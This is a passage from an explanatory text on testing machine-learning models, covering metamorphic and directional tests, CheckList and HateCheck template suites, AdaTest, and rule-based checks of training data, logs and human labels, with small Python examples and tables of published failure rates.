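For the figures on simple changes, the researchers counted only changes that left a model's average error close to its usual level, because a large rotation, for example, may alter the correct steering angle. This removes many invalid tests, but it also removes any valid change that makes most of the model's predictions wrong, such as a blur.

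Liao recommends looking at a model's results separately for each strength of a change. A model might work well on images rotated by less than 10 degrees and badly beyond that. Its average result over all rotations would be poor, but it could still be useful where cameras rarely tilt more than 10 degrees.

### Directional tests and the price of a smaller house

Sometimes the developer knows in which direction a change to the input should move the output. Ribeiro and colleagues added "You are lame." to the end of tweets addressed to airlines and counted a case as a failure if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. They did not require the score to fall, which is sensible because a furious tweet may already have the lowest possible score.

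Jordan gives two directional rules for a model that predicts house prices. With everything else held constant, adding bathrooms should not lower the price, and reducing the floor area should not raise it. A test of the rule about floor area could look like this:

```
def smaller_house_fails(model, house, cut=0.10, tolerance=0.01):
    area = house["floor_area"] * (1 - cut)
    smaller = dict(house, floor_area=area)
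    return model(smaller) > model(house) * (1 + tolerance)
```

The function copies the house, reduces its floor area by 10% and leaves the other details unchanged. The cut is small because removing 90% would produce a house unlike anything in the training data. The tolerance is 1%, so if the model values the original house at £300,000, the test fails when it values the smaller version above £303,000. The tolerance is a percentage because a rise of £3,000 is trivial for a mansion but not for a small flat.

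Jordan describes a model that fails this test, in an example where the new prediction is higher than the original label (the recorded price). It is safer to compare the new prediction with the model's prediction for the original house, as the function does. Suppose a house sold for £300,000, and the model predicts £320,000 for it and £310,000 for the smaller version. The prediction correctly falls, but it is still above the recorded price.

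The cause in Jordan's example is that the data did not include location. Small homes were more common in cities, where prices are higher, so the model learned that smaller homes cost more. Four invented homes show how this happens:

| Location | Floor area (m²) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| City | 50 | £400,000 |
| City | 70 | £440,000 |
| Countryside | 120 | £240,000 |
| Countryside | 160 | £280,000 |

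In each location the larger home costs more. But without the location column, the best-fit straight line through the four points falls by about £1,570 per extra square metre.

### Whether the model, the data or the rule is at fault

The training program in this example worked correctly, because small homes in the data really were more expensive. If an estate agent uses the model only to estimate prices for similar homes, the pattern may even make the estimates more accurate. It becomes harmful when an owner uses the model to decide whether to build an extension. The rule holds everything else constant, including the location, but a model without location data cannot do that. The main fault is therefore in the data, and the remedy is to record each home's location. Data on more homes would not help if it also lacked locations.

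In other cases the rule is wrong. Jordan's rule about bathrooms seems just as reasonable, but a fourth bathroom in a small flat takes space from the bedrooms and might lower the flat's actual price. A developer who trusted the rule would then try to fix a model that was already right.

*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) describes a pilot study of three models that predict heart disease. The models did well on a standard metric, ranking a patient with the disease above one without it 85% to 90% of the time. The researchers then applied five rules to 61 test patients. One rule said that an increase in ST depression, a warning sign on an electrocardiogram, should not lower the predicted risk. All three models broke this rule in 77% to 87% of the cases where it applied. One of them, a logistic regression, multiplies each of the patient's measurements by a learned number and adds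 the results. Its number for ST depression was negative, so a worse reading lowered the predicted risk.

The ranking score was a poor way to detect this kind of error. When the researchers deliberately reversed a sign in the models, the score changed by at most 0.007 in a small neural network and not at all in the logistic regression.

Under another rule in the study, a patient's sex should not change the prediction. The models violated this rule in 28% to 87% of cases. These violations are much weaker evidence of error, because heart disease tends to develop earlier in men than in women, so a model may be right to use sex.

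Failures can also result from the choice of source inputs. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) checked whether the outputs of ten models moved in only one direction as an input rose. Each model was tested on 10,000 random points, and between 0.61% and 35.45% of them broke this rule, depending on the model. But random points may not resemble any real case. One breast-cancer example in the paper has a standard error of −0.6, which is impossible because standard errors cannot be negative. Failures on real patients' records would be more worrying.

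Developers can also build a directional rule into a model. *Talking Trees* (2025) compared several ways of doing this, including LightGBM, a widely used program for training models on tables of data. LightGBM can guarantee that an output never falls as a chosen input rises. The model then always passes the test, but the fault the test was meant to reveal may remain. If Jordan's developer imposed this constraint without adding locations, the model would pass the floor-area test and still be unable to distinguish a city flat from a country cottage.

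### Planted bugs in image classifiers

A mistake in the training code can also cause a failure. In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) argued that developers should rule this out first, because more training data cannot fix a programming error. They looked for relations that must hold for any data if the code is correct.

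One of their programs recognised handwritten digits with a support vector machine, a classifier that learns boundaries between classes. Each image was a list of 64 pixel values. The researchers put the pixels of every training and test image into the same new order, retrained the model, and required each test image to get the same class as before and a score within 0.000001 of the original. The new order made the digits unreadable to people, but it should not affect the results because the algorithm compares images through sums over their pixels, which are the same in any order.

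Another relation applied to the simplest version of this classifier and needed no retraining. The score D(x) says how far an image x lies from a boundary. If one doubles and then triples every pixel value, the score must rise or fall in equal steps:

D(2x) − D(x) = D(3x) − D(2x)

For example, if the three scores are 1.1, 2.6 and 4.1, both steps are 1.5 and the test passes. The researchers used the support vector machine's equations to prove that it satisfies this relation and the others. The relations are as exact as the rule about squares, which is why the tolerance could be so small.

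The second program was ResNet, a neural network that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes. Its relations included swapping the red, green and blue channels in all the training and test images. The researchers planted bugs in both programs, and their tests caught 71%. Artificial bugs may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so the figure is only a rough guide. The tests also don't measure how good the model is, so a classifier trained on wrongly labelled digits would pass all of them if its code were correct.

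### Irrelevant laser points

Some output relations require the first output to be a subset of the second, rather than requiring equality or a change in a particular direction. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that looks for lesions in a medical image. If a tester adds a separate region to the image, the program should still find everything it found before, and it may find more.

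In 2018, researchers applied a rule of this kind to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. According to Baidu's specification, Apollo's obstacle detector takes LIDAR points and first discards those outside the drivable area, such as points from buildings and trees. The researchers added a few random points outside that area, as dust or sensor noise might, and required the detector to still detect every obstacle it had detected on the road before.

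The test used 1,000 recorded frames for each amount of noise. The detector found fewer obstacles than in the original frames in 2.7% of cases with 10 extra points, 12.1% with 100, and 33.5% with 1,000. A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was below 1%. In one case, adding 10 points made a pedestrian disappear from the output. Baidu confirmed the problem and suggested training the model on similar altered data.

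This is stronger evidence than most failures of a loose rule, because the rule came from the developer's specification. The researchers compared only the number of obstacles, so they would have missed a frame in which one real obstacle vanished and one false obstacle appeared. However, they did not test the part of Apollo that tracks obstacles from frame to frame, so the car might still have tracked a pedestrian who was missing from one frame.

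Later work suggests this sensitivity was not unique to that version of Apollo. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) tested five detectors, including Apollo's, and found that random disturbances of less than two centimetres could change a detection count by up to 17.5%.

*SETA* (2026) applied a subset rule in the opposite direction to a vision system for railway vehicles, in which an object detector decides which of five image classifiers to run. Any classifier that the detector runs on the changed image must also have run on the original. This rule catches objects that the detector wrongly adds, whereas the Apollo rule catches objects that it loses.

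### Symmetry and transitivity

Many models compare two inputs, and the order of the inputs often should not change the output. For a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates, this symmetry rule is f(a, b) = f(b, a). Ribeiro and colleagues found that two research models broke the rule in 4.4% and 2.2% of cases.

Chen and colleagues used symmetry to test a program that finds the shortest route between two points. Checking that a route is the shortest can be very hard, but if the map has no one-way streets, the shortest route from a to c must be as long as the shortest route from c to a. Symmetry also holds for only some sentences. Swapping the names preserves the meaning of "Anna is married to Ben" but not of "Anna is Ben's mother."

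Under transitivity, a model that classifies question a as a duplicate of both b and c should also classify b as a duplicate of c. This rule depends on the model's earlier outputs as well as on the inputs, so it needs a slightly broader definition than the one above. Zheng and colleagues use one that allows a relation to involve all the inputs and outputs together.

Transitivity is risky when the comparison is a matter of degree. One might accept "How do I learn Python quickly?" as a duplicate of both "How do I learn Python?" and "How do I learn to program quickly?", but those two are harder to accept as duplicates of each other. The collection by Cho and colleagues includes a more cautious rule. If one sentence implies a second and the second implies a third, the model must not label the first and third as contradictory. This rule catches fewer errors, since the model may still wrongly call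 the two sentences unrelated, but it rarely flags a correct answer.

### A catalogue of 191 relations

Cho and colleagues looked for relations that researchers had already used for language. Their search returned 1,024 papers published between 1998, when Chen and colleagues proposed the method, and June 2024. The 44 papers that met their criteria all dated from 2018 or later. From these, they extracted 191 distinct relations for 24 tasks, including translation, summarisation and question answering.

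Most of the relations require the outputs to be equivalent, and the next most common kind requires them to differ. The table shows a few of the relations.

| Change to the input | Required output | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym | Equivalent | Several |
| Translate the text into another language and back | Equivalent | Several |
| Exchange "before" and "after" | Different | Question answering |
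| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | Stronger | Sentiment |
| Add positive sentences one by one | Gradually more positive | Sentiment |
| Swap two names in a one-way relationship | Opposite relationship | Finding relationships in text |

The total of 191 overstates the variety because it includes close variants. For example, replacing any word with a synonym, replacing only nouns, and replacing words in only one of two sentences count as separate relations because they may catch different errors. The number of relations for each task is also a poor measure of how much research the task has received. Sentiment analysis has 32 relations, but 20 come from one paper, while the 24 for translation come from 14 studies. Cho and colleagues left out papers that tested only for bias, so the catalogue does not fully cover rules about names or gender.

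A relation in the catalogue may not suit a particular text. Several entries allow shuffling sentences, but a review that begins "I used to love this hotel" may depend on its order. Under one entry, changing the tense should leave sentiment the same, while under another it should change the answer to a question. Relations that require a different output are weak checks, because any new answer will pass. If a model answers that Anna arrived before Ben, and the tester then swaps "before" and "after" in the question, the right answer and a nonsensical one would both pass.

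## Writing many simple test cases from templates

A minimum functionality test checks each output against a known right answer instead of comparing two outputs. A developer who writes ten negated sentences by hand may happen to choose ten that the model can handle. CheckList, published by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020, lets a developer generate hundreds of sentences from one template.

### A grid of skills and test types

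A CheckList user begins with a grid. Each row is a language skill, and the three columns are minimum functionality, invariance and directional tests. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten skills to start with, including vocabulary, negation, the order of events, resistance to typing errors, and working out who did what to whom. The user then tries to think of tests for each cell. Part of the grid for Google's sentiment service looked like this, with failure rates in the cells and dashes where there was no test:

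| Skill | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names of people and places | 0.0% | 20.8% | – |
| Negation | 76.4% | – | – |

The row for names shows why one type of test may not be enough. Google's service passed every simple test of names but often changed its prediction when the researchers replaced a place name in a real tweet.

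### One template worked by hand

The 76.4% in the grid comes from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Each word in braces is a gap, and each gap has a list of words that can fill it. The program builds a sentence from every combination. With short lists, the Python code looks like this:

```
from itertools import product

negations = ["didn't", "can't say I"]
verbs = ["love", "like"]
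things = ["food", "flight", "service"]

cases = [f"I {n} {v} the {t}."
         for n, v, t in product(negations, verbs, things)]
failures = [c for c in cases if model(c) != "negative"]
failure_rate = len(failures) / len(cases)
```

The lists contain two, two and three entries, so the template gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food." to "I can't say I like the service." The right label for all of them is "negative", so the developer labels the template once instead of labelling each sentence. Suppose an invented model makes these errors:

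| Negation | With "love" | With "like" | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| didn't | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| can't say I | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 83% |
| Both | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 42% |

The overall failure rate is 5/12, or about 42%, but the breakdown by phrase is more useful. The model handles "didn't" but fails on almost every case with "can't say I". A developer who had tested only "didn't" would have wrongly concluded that the model could handle negation.

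Six negations, ten verbs and ten things give 600 sentences, but these are not 600 independent pieces of evidence. If the model always fails on two of the six negations and never on the others, its failure rate is 33%. If the developer had left one of those two off the list, the rate would have been 20%, and a confidence interval based on hundreds of sentences would not have revealed the problem. Because the failure rate depends on the developer's word lists, it is safer to use it to compare two models on the same sentences than to estimate how well a model handles negation in general.

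A mislabeled template also makes every test case built from it wrong. In their results, Ribeiro and colleagues print the example "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." with "negative" as the expected label, which is presumably a misprint but shows the kind of mistake a template would repeat.

### Words for the gaps

A template needs good word lists, and people tend to run out of ideas after the first few words. CheckList gets suggestions from RoBERTa, a language model trained to predict missing words in text. The user types "I really {mask} the flight." and RoBERTa returns words for the gap, such as "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The user sorts them into positive, negative and neutral lists, which can fill gaps in other templates.

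The sorting is necessary because RoBERTa suggests words that fit the sentence, whatever their meaning, and a "regret" in the list of positive verbs would produce wrong labels. The suggestions for "This is a good {mask}" need no sorting, since "good" makes the sentence positive with almost any noun. The software can also restrict suggestions to synonyms or antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of relations between words. It includes lists of first names, cities, countries, nationalities and religions.

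### Altering real sentences

Templates suit skills that are rare in real data or hard to separate there from other clues. For invariance and directional tests, developers can instead write a function that alters real text. Ribeiro and colleagues took unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines and replaced "Cuba" with "Canada" or "Sharon" with "Erin", swapped two neighbouring letters to imitate a typing error, or added a random username or web address.

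Such a function is harder to write than a template because it has to work on text the developer has never seen. Once written, it turns every suitable tweet into a test, so the tests contain the slang and clutter of real messages.

### Three commercial services in late 2019

In November 2019, the researchers ran their tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold to other companies. They got similar results in April 2020. The table gives some of the failure rates.

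| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence with an opinion word | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| Replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Replace a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Add a random username or web address | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Present opinion should outweigh past one | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% |
| Negated negative ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
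| Negation at the end ("…would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

These figures are seven years old, and they overstate how bad the services were at the time because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to print tests with high failure rates. Still, the failures were avoidable with the technology of the time. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of the tests with negation at the end, and both it and BERT did better than the commercial services on almost every test that didn't require a "neutral" answer. This is surprising because the companies advertised their services for social media and had customers reporting errors to them.

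All three services correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. The researchers concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests, and later work, described below, supported their caution.

### Duplicate questions and doctors

The researchers also tested BERT and RoBERTa on deciding whether two questions have the same meaning. Both models were right about 91% of the time on the standard benchmark, which is better than the human score. But when two questions differed only in using "before" or "after", as in "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", BERT wrongly treated them as duplicates in 98.0% of cases and RoBERTa in 34.4%.

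A model could fail a test like this by answering "duplicate" whenever two questions share most of their words. The researchers' tests on word order make that explanation less likely for RoBERTa. "Is Nicole related to Heather?" means the same when the names are swapped, while "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" does not. RoBERTa got every pair of both kinds wrong, so it must have answered "not a duplicate" to the first kind and "duplicate" to the second. If it had given the same answer to every pair, it would have passed one of the two tests. Developers can learn more from a failure if they also write a matching test with the opposite answer.

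Templates also allow controlled comparisons, because the developer can change one word list and keep everything else the same. The researchers tested a version of BERT that answers questions about a short text. They used the text "{P1} is not a {PROF}, {P2} is." and the question "Who is a {PROF}?" The correct answer is always {P2}, the second person named.

| Profession | Correct answer is a woman | Correct answer is a man |
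|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 89.1% failed | 3.2% failed |
| Secretary | 4.0% failed | 60.5% failed |

The pattern of failure rates shows that the model relied on stereotypes about who does which job. If it had merely been bad at negation, the rates would have been similar in every cell. It would be hard to demonstrate the reliance on stereotypes this clearly with naturally occurring text.

### Do people find more bugs this way?

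Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already used public benchmarks and its own test sets for negation and emojis, and had gone through many rounds of fixing errors that customers reported. In a session of about five hours, the team devised roughly 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Some of the tests covered things the researchers had not thought of, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation like "I wish it was good".

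The team found many bugs it had not known about and planned to fix them, which is encouraging because it had already tested the service thoroughly. But the paper doesn't say how many bugs the team found, and the researchers helped write the tests. There was also no comparison group, so five hours of concentrated work with another method might have found new bugs too.

A second study did have a comparison group. The researchers gave 18 practitioners two hours to test BERT on duplicate questions, using only minimum functionality tests. Six worked without help, six received the list of skills, and six received both the list and the software for templates and word suggestions. Participants rated each failure from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (so severe that a model with it should not be in use). The table gives the average per participant.

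| | No help | List of skills | Skills and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Skills tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Total severity of bugs | 10.8 | 21.7 | 23.7 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of skills seems to account for most of the benefit. It doubled the total severity of the bugs participants found, from 10.8 to 21.7. Adding templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but raised total severity only to 23.7, a difference well within the variation between participants. The researchers believe that people without templates sometimes tested the right skill but missed the bug because they had too few examples. That is plausible, but six people per group are too few to confirm it.

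Participants rated the bugs they had found, and this could have favoured the groups with more guidance. To check, the researchers had another person rate the same bugs, and the totals were nearly identical.

### HateCheck

CheckList is a general method, so a team that adopts it still has to decide which behaviours matter for its task. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech detection models in *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems penalise people who quote a hateful message to condemn it, so HateCheck includes a test for this.

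The researchers started from 59 candidate behaviours and kept 29. They dropped those without an agreed right answer, such as hateful jokes. Eighteen of the 29 resulting tests contain hateful sentences. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, so a model that reacts to single words will fail them.

Most of the cases came from 460 templates, and the researchers had five people label every case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the cases. When fewer than four agreed, the researchers removed the case and all others from its template, which left 3,728 cases.

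They then tested two versions of BERT and two commercial services, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat, in December 2020 and January 2021. The failure rates below include those of the first BERT model.

| Type of sentence | Right label | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]." | Hateful | 11.4% | 1.4% | 92.1% |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | Not hateful | 87.2% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
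| Quoting hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 73.4% | 84.4% | 20.2% |

SiftNinja labelled nearly everything as harmless and missed 91% of all the hateful cases, so its top score on negated hate doesn't show that it handles negation well. Perspective had the opposite problem of flagging harmless sentences. It returns a percentage, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as hateful. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer harmless sentences but missed more hateful ones.

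The templates also allowed comparisons between groups of people, using the same 421 sentences for each group with only the group's name changed. The first BERT model misclassified 65% of the sentences about women, compared with 26% to 31% for each of the six other groups. Perspective misclassified about 20% for every group.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages. It left out two of the original tests, on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. Machine translation alone therefore cannot adapt a suite of this kind to other languages.

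### Searching for failures with a language model

A template varies the words but keeps the sentence structure, so it can miss a failure that depends on structure. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, presented a tool called AdaTest that has a language model write whole sentences. It works in a loop:

1. The user supplies a few tests on one topic, which the model under test may well pass.
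2. The software puts about seven of them into a prompt for a language model (the researchers used GPT-3), which writes dozens of similar tests.
3. The software runs these on the model under test and ranks them by how badly the model fails.
4. The user reads the top few, discards the invalid ones and keeps the rest, which go into the next prompt.

Each round therefore starts from sentences closer to a failure. In one session with Microsoft's sentiment service, the user began with "This is not good", which the service rated 0% likely to be positive. Later suggestions about pizza and escargot scored 28% and then 60%, and the user ended with "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which scored 94%.

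Ten specialists used both AdaTest and CheckList, with eight minutes for each task, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. They also found failures on topics where the templates from 2020 had found few or none. Microsoft's service had passed every earlier test of negated praise, but participants found that it labelled "I didn't think the food was that good" as positive. It also labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative, although it had passed the template tests about identity. Microsoft may have changed the service in the meantime, but it is more likely that the templates were too narrow.

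In another experiment, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that Perspective would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a tool that only showed the model's prediction as they typed. They always used AdaTest second, after some practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice explains at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as fast.

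AdaTest cannot replace templates for measurement. Templates give a failure rate for a fixed set of sentences, which a developer can compare across models. AdaTest searches for failures, so the share of its tests that a model fails does not show how often the model makes mistakes. Ten failures might be unrelated rare errors or examples of one common fault.

### Suites written largely by machine

Language models can also write a fixed test suite. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) has two sets of hate-speech tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. For the first, translators adapted HateCheck's templates with the help of language models, and native speakers checked 16,415 of the resulting cases. For the second, a language model wrote 19,802 new cases from examples, and native speakers checked only 400 of them.

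The second method was much cheaper but less reliable. Native speakers judged 72% of the machine-written cases they checked to be of high quality. For the template cases, the paper gives both 83% and 89%. The machine-written cases also did not always test the intended behaviour. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their average score for this was 0.70 in Thai and 0.47 in Indonesian. A developer who saw a high failure rate on "negated hate" could not be sure that the sentences contained negated hate, and would lose the main advantage of a model test over a metric.

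### Results for newer models

Hate-speech suites still expose some of the weaknesses that Röttger and colleagues found in 2020. Ng and colleagues ran their suite on twelve language models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek. Most handled direct threats, slurs and hateful profanity well. They did worst on sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it, and also struggled with negated hate. The best model, o3, reached F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.89 on the template cases, depending on the language. OpenAI released o3 in 2025, and newer models may do better.

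The failures are less extreme on sentiment. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) altered inputs by skill, much as CheckList does, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the altered sentiment tests and Gemini passed 74% to 90%. Gemini did worst on the order of events, with 13 errors in 50 cases. With so few cases, its true failure rate on such inputs could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 40%. These failure rates are still far below the near-total failures of 2019, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of tests differ.

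Most recently, Yoon and colleagues asked eight models paired questions about negation. When the "not" changed a model's answer, 87% to 98% of the new answers belonged to the right category, such as another city in place of Madrid. The models rarely produced nonsense, so their main fault was repeating the original answer.

When developers run an old suite on a modern language model, the result depends on the prompt as well as the model. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, ran HateCheck on three small models with different definitions of hate speech in the prompt. The choice of definition affected performance, but no kind of definition was best for every model. A model may also have seen the suite during training, since anyone can download it. In that case a failure is still informative, but a pass is less so. Melis and colleagues could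 rule out this exposure for only one of their three models.

### The objection that template sentences are artificial

Few real reviews consist only of a sentence like "I can't say I like the service", so a model's failures on such sentences may be a poor guide to its performance on real reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made test sets often look little like real data, and they recommend CheckList as a supplement to benchmarks, not as a replacement.

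Defenders of template tests argue that simplicity makes the tests informative. A real review can contain other clues that let a model label it correctly while ignoring a "not". A template removes those clues, so a developer can trace a wrong answer to the one skill that the sentence requires. The sentences also need to be ordinary enough to have clear answers, and HateCheck's were. Its annotators could mark cases as unrealistic, and only 23 of the original 3,901 received that mark, each from one annotator.

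This answers the objection for diagnosis, but a failure rate on templates does not estimate how often users will meet the problem. If a model fails on every sentence with a negation at the end, and one review in a thousand has that form, the bug affects at most 0.1% of reviews. A developer needs real data to find out how common the form is before deciding whether the bug is worth fixing.

Template sentences can also make models look better than they are, although critics tend to assume the opposite. On Ng and colleagues' machine-written cases, which are about 50% longer and more colloquial than their template cases, o3's F1 score was lower in all four languages, falling from 0.89 to 0.82 in Indonesian. Wrong labels in the machine-written cases may explain some of the drop. But AdaTest also found failures where plain templates had found none, which suggests that template sentences are sometimes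 too easy.

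## Running the rules over training data and logs

Most teams already have the real data they need to find out how common a fault is. Developers can run model assertions over the training set, which pairs each input with a label, and over the logs of a deployed model, which pair each input with the model's output.

### The procedure

1. Collect the stored inputs together with the model's outputs or the human labels.
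2. Group the records that belong together, such as all frames from one camera, all readings from one patient or all the steps a language-model agent took on one task. Sort each group by time.
3. Apply every rule to every group.
4. For each broken rule, store the rule's name, the severity score and enough detail to find the records again.
5. Rank each rule's flags, with the most severe first.
6. Read a sample by hand and note which flags are real errors.

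In Python, steps 2 to 5 look roughly like this:

```
from collections import defaultdict

def run_rules(records, rules):
    groups = defaultdict(list)
    for r in records:
        groups[r["group"]].append(r)
    flags = []
    for key, group in groups.items():
        group.sort(key=lambda r: r["time"])
        for name, rule in rules.items():
            severity = rule(group)
            if severity > 0:
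                flags.append((name, severity, key))
    return sorted(flags, key=lambda f: (f[0], -f[1]))
```

The last line ranks each rule's flags separately because the rules use different scales, so their scores can't be used to judge whether four vanishing cars are worse than two impossible speeds.

The right sample for step 6 depends on its purpose. Reading the top of the list finds serious errors quickly, but it can make a rule look more precise than it is. To estimate precision, the developer should draw flags at random, as Kang and colleagues did with 50 flags for each rule. The developer can also use the flags to choose which data to label next.

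### What a log must contain

Different rules need different information from the log:

| Rule | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| A vehicle does not briefly vanish | The camera, the time and the boxes for every frame |
| Camera and LIDAR agree | Both models' boxes for the same moment, and the positions of the sensors |
| A heart rhythm lasts at least 30 seconds | The recording's identifier and the time of each label |
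| Changing a name does not change the score | The full text, and access to the model |

Recording the model's version and settings also helps the developer see whether most of the flags come from one version or setting. Sampling a log to save space can make it useless for some rules. If a team keeps a random 1% of video frames, nearly every frame loses its neighbours, and the flicker rule has almost nothing to compare. Keeping every frame from 1% of the videos takes the same space and preserves the neighbouring frames.

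Kang and colleagues sort model assertions into four classes. Developers can check three of these, which cover consistency, domain knowledge and valid inputs, using stored records alone. The fourth class, perturbation, includes invariance tests and requires developers to run the model again on altered inputs. If the model has changed since the log was made, they should also rerun the original inputs, because otherwise a difference between the stored and new outputs could come from the update rather than the altered input.

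### Checking human labels

A model assertion works the same way whether a model or a person produced the output. For example, a car that vanishes for one frame is implausible whether a person or a model drew the boxes. Kang and colleagues were surprised to find that several groups wanted to check human labels. Human labels usually have no confidence score, so reviewers usually can't look for errors by checking the least confident cases. Another common method is to compare labellers, but some labelling companies do not reveal who produced which label.

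The researchers tried one rule on labels they had bought from Scale AI, a company that also supplied several makers of self-driving cars. Scale's workers drew 469 boxes on 1,000 random frames of traffic video. An automatic tracker followed each object from frame to frame, and the rule required the object's label to stay the same. The researchers checked the boxes by hand and found that all were in the right place but 32 had the wrong class. The rule had caught 4 of these, a recall of 12.5%. With so few errors, the true recall could plausibly be from about 4% to 29%.

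Choosing frames at random probably lowered the recall, since many vehicles may have appeared in only one labelled frame. The paper does not report how many correct labels the rule flagged, so the rule's precision on human labels is unknown.

*Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (Freund, Naumann and colleagues, 2026) describes nine rules that engineers at the German rail infrastructure company DB InfraGO wrote to check the annotations in OSDaR23, a public dataset for training driverless trains. One rule flags any track that extends above the horizon, another flags any track whose left rail is to the right of its right rail, and a third flags any person more than three metres tall. The rules read only the annotation files, so they can run without loading the camera images or laser data.

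The rules found 35,931 errors among 1,651,208 annotations and attributes, or 2.18%, in a dataset that human reviewers had already checked once. The engineers reviewed every flag by hand and measured a precision of 100% for six rules and 96% or 97% for the other three. One false alarm was a construction vehicle whose fully extended excavator arm made it taller than the rule allowed. The engineers accepted a few such cases because looser limits would miss real errors. They did not measure recall, and the 2.18% covers only nine types of error. For example, no rule checks for pedestrians the labellers missed.

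A team can also run rules while people are still labelling. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber AI Solutions that splits written guidelines into individual rules. Ordinary code checks format rules, such as "each message has between 20 and 150 words", and language models check the rest. On an artificial benchmark, precision was 100% for format rules, 91% for simple rules about wording and 40% for subjective rules, such as keeping a professional tone.

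During a month of real use, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the flagged problems and dismissed 18% as false alarms. These figures depend on annotators judging their own work, and some may have accepted a suggestion because that was easier than disputing it. Even so, the benchmark suggests that a team should write a guideline as plain code whenever it can.

### Learning typical values from existing labels

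One weakness of hand-written rules, as the excavator example shows, is that somebody has to choose every limit. Developers also have to invent severity scores, and a higher score may not mean an error is more likely. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* proposes learning what is normal from the organisation's existing labels. The method is called Learned Observation Assertions, and the software that implements it is called Fixy.

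The user gives Fixy a rule for deciding which boxes describe the same object, such as an overlap of more than 0.5. Fixy uses this rule to match boxes from different sources at the same moment and to link them over time into a track. The user also supplies functions that each calculate a property, such as a box's volume or a vehicle's speed. Every function in the researchers' tests took fewer than six lines of code.

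Fixy then calculates these properties for all the existing labels and fits a smooth curve showing how common each value is. A speed of 30 miles per hour gets a high likelihood and 300 gets a low one, without anyone choosing a limit. Fixy learns separate curves for each class, because a volume of 45 cubic metres is plausible for a truck but not for a pedestrian.

The score of a track is an average over its n measured properties:

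score = (1/n) · Σ ln f(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the likelihood of property i, and the user chooses the function f to suit the type of error. To find objects that human labellers missed, the user runs a detection model over the same data and discards every track that contains a human label. Setting f(p) = p then puts the most plausible remaining tracks first, since these are probably real objects that the labellers missed. To find a model's errors, the user sets f(p) = 1 − p, which puts the least plausible tracks first.

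The first row below uses the paper's example of a truck, seen in two frames, that labellers missed. The second uses an invented example of a "ghost", an object the model reported that was not there.

| Track | Likelihoods (two volumes, one speed) | Score when looking for missing labels | Score when looking for model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.37, 0.39, 0.21 | −1.17 | −0.40 |
| Ghost | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 | −4.01 | −0.02 |

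Higher scores come first, so the truck leads the search for missing labels and the ghost leads the search for model errors.

### Label errors in a driving dataset

The researchers tested Fixy on 46 scenes from a public dataset released by the ride-hailing company Lyft, and on their own organisation's data. Professional labelling companies had labelled both. The abstract of *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* reports label errors in 70% of the Lyft scenes, meaning that 32 of the 46 contained at least one error. In all 32, at least one error was among Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates.

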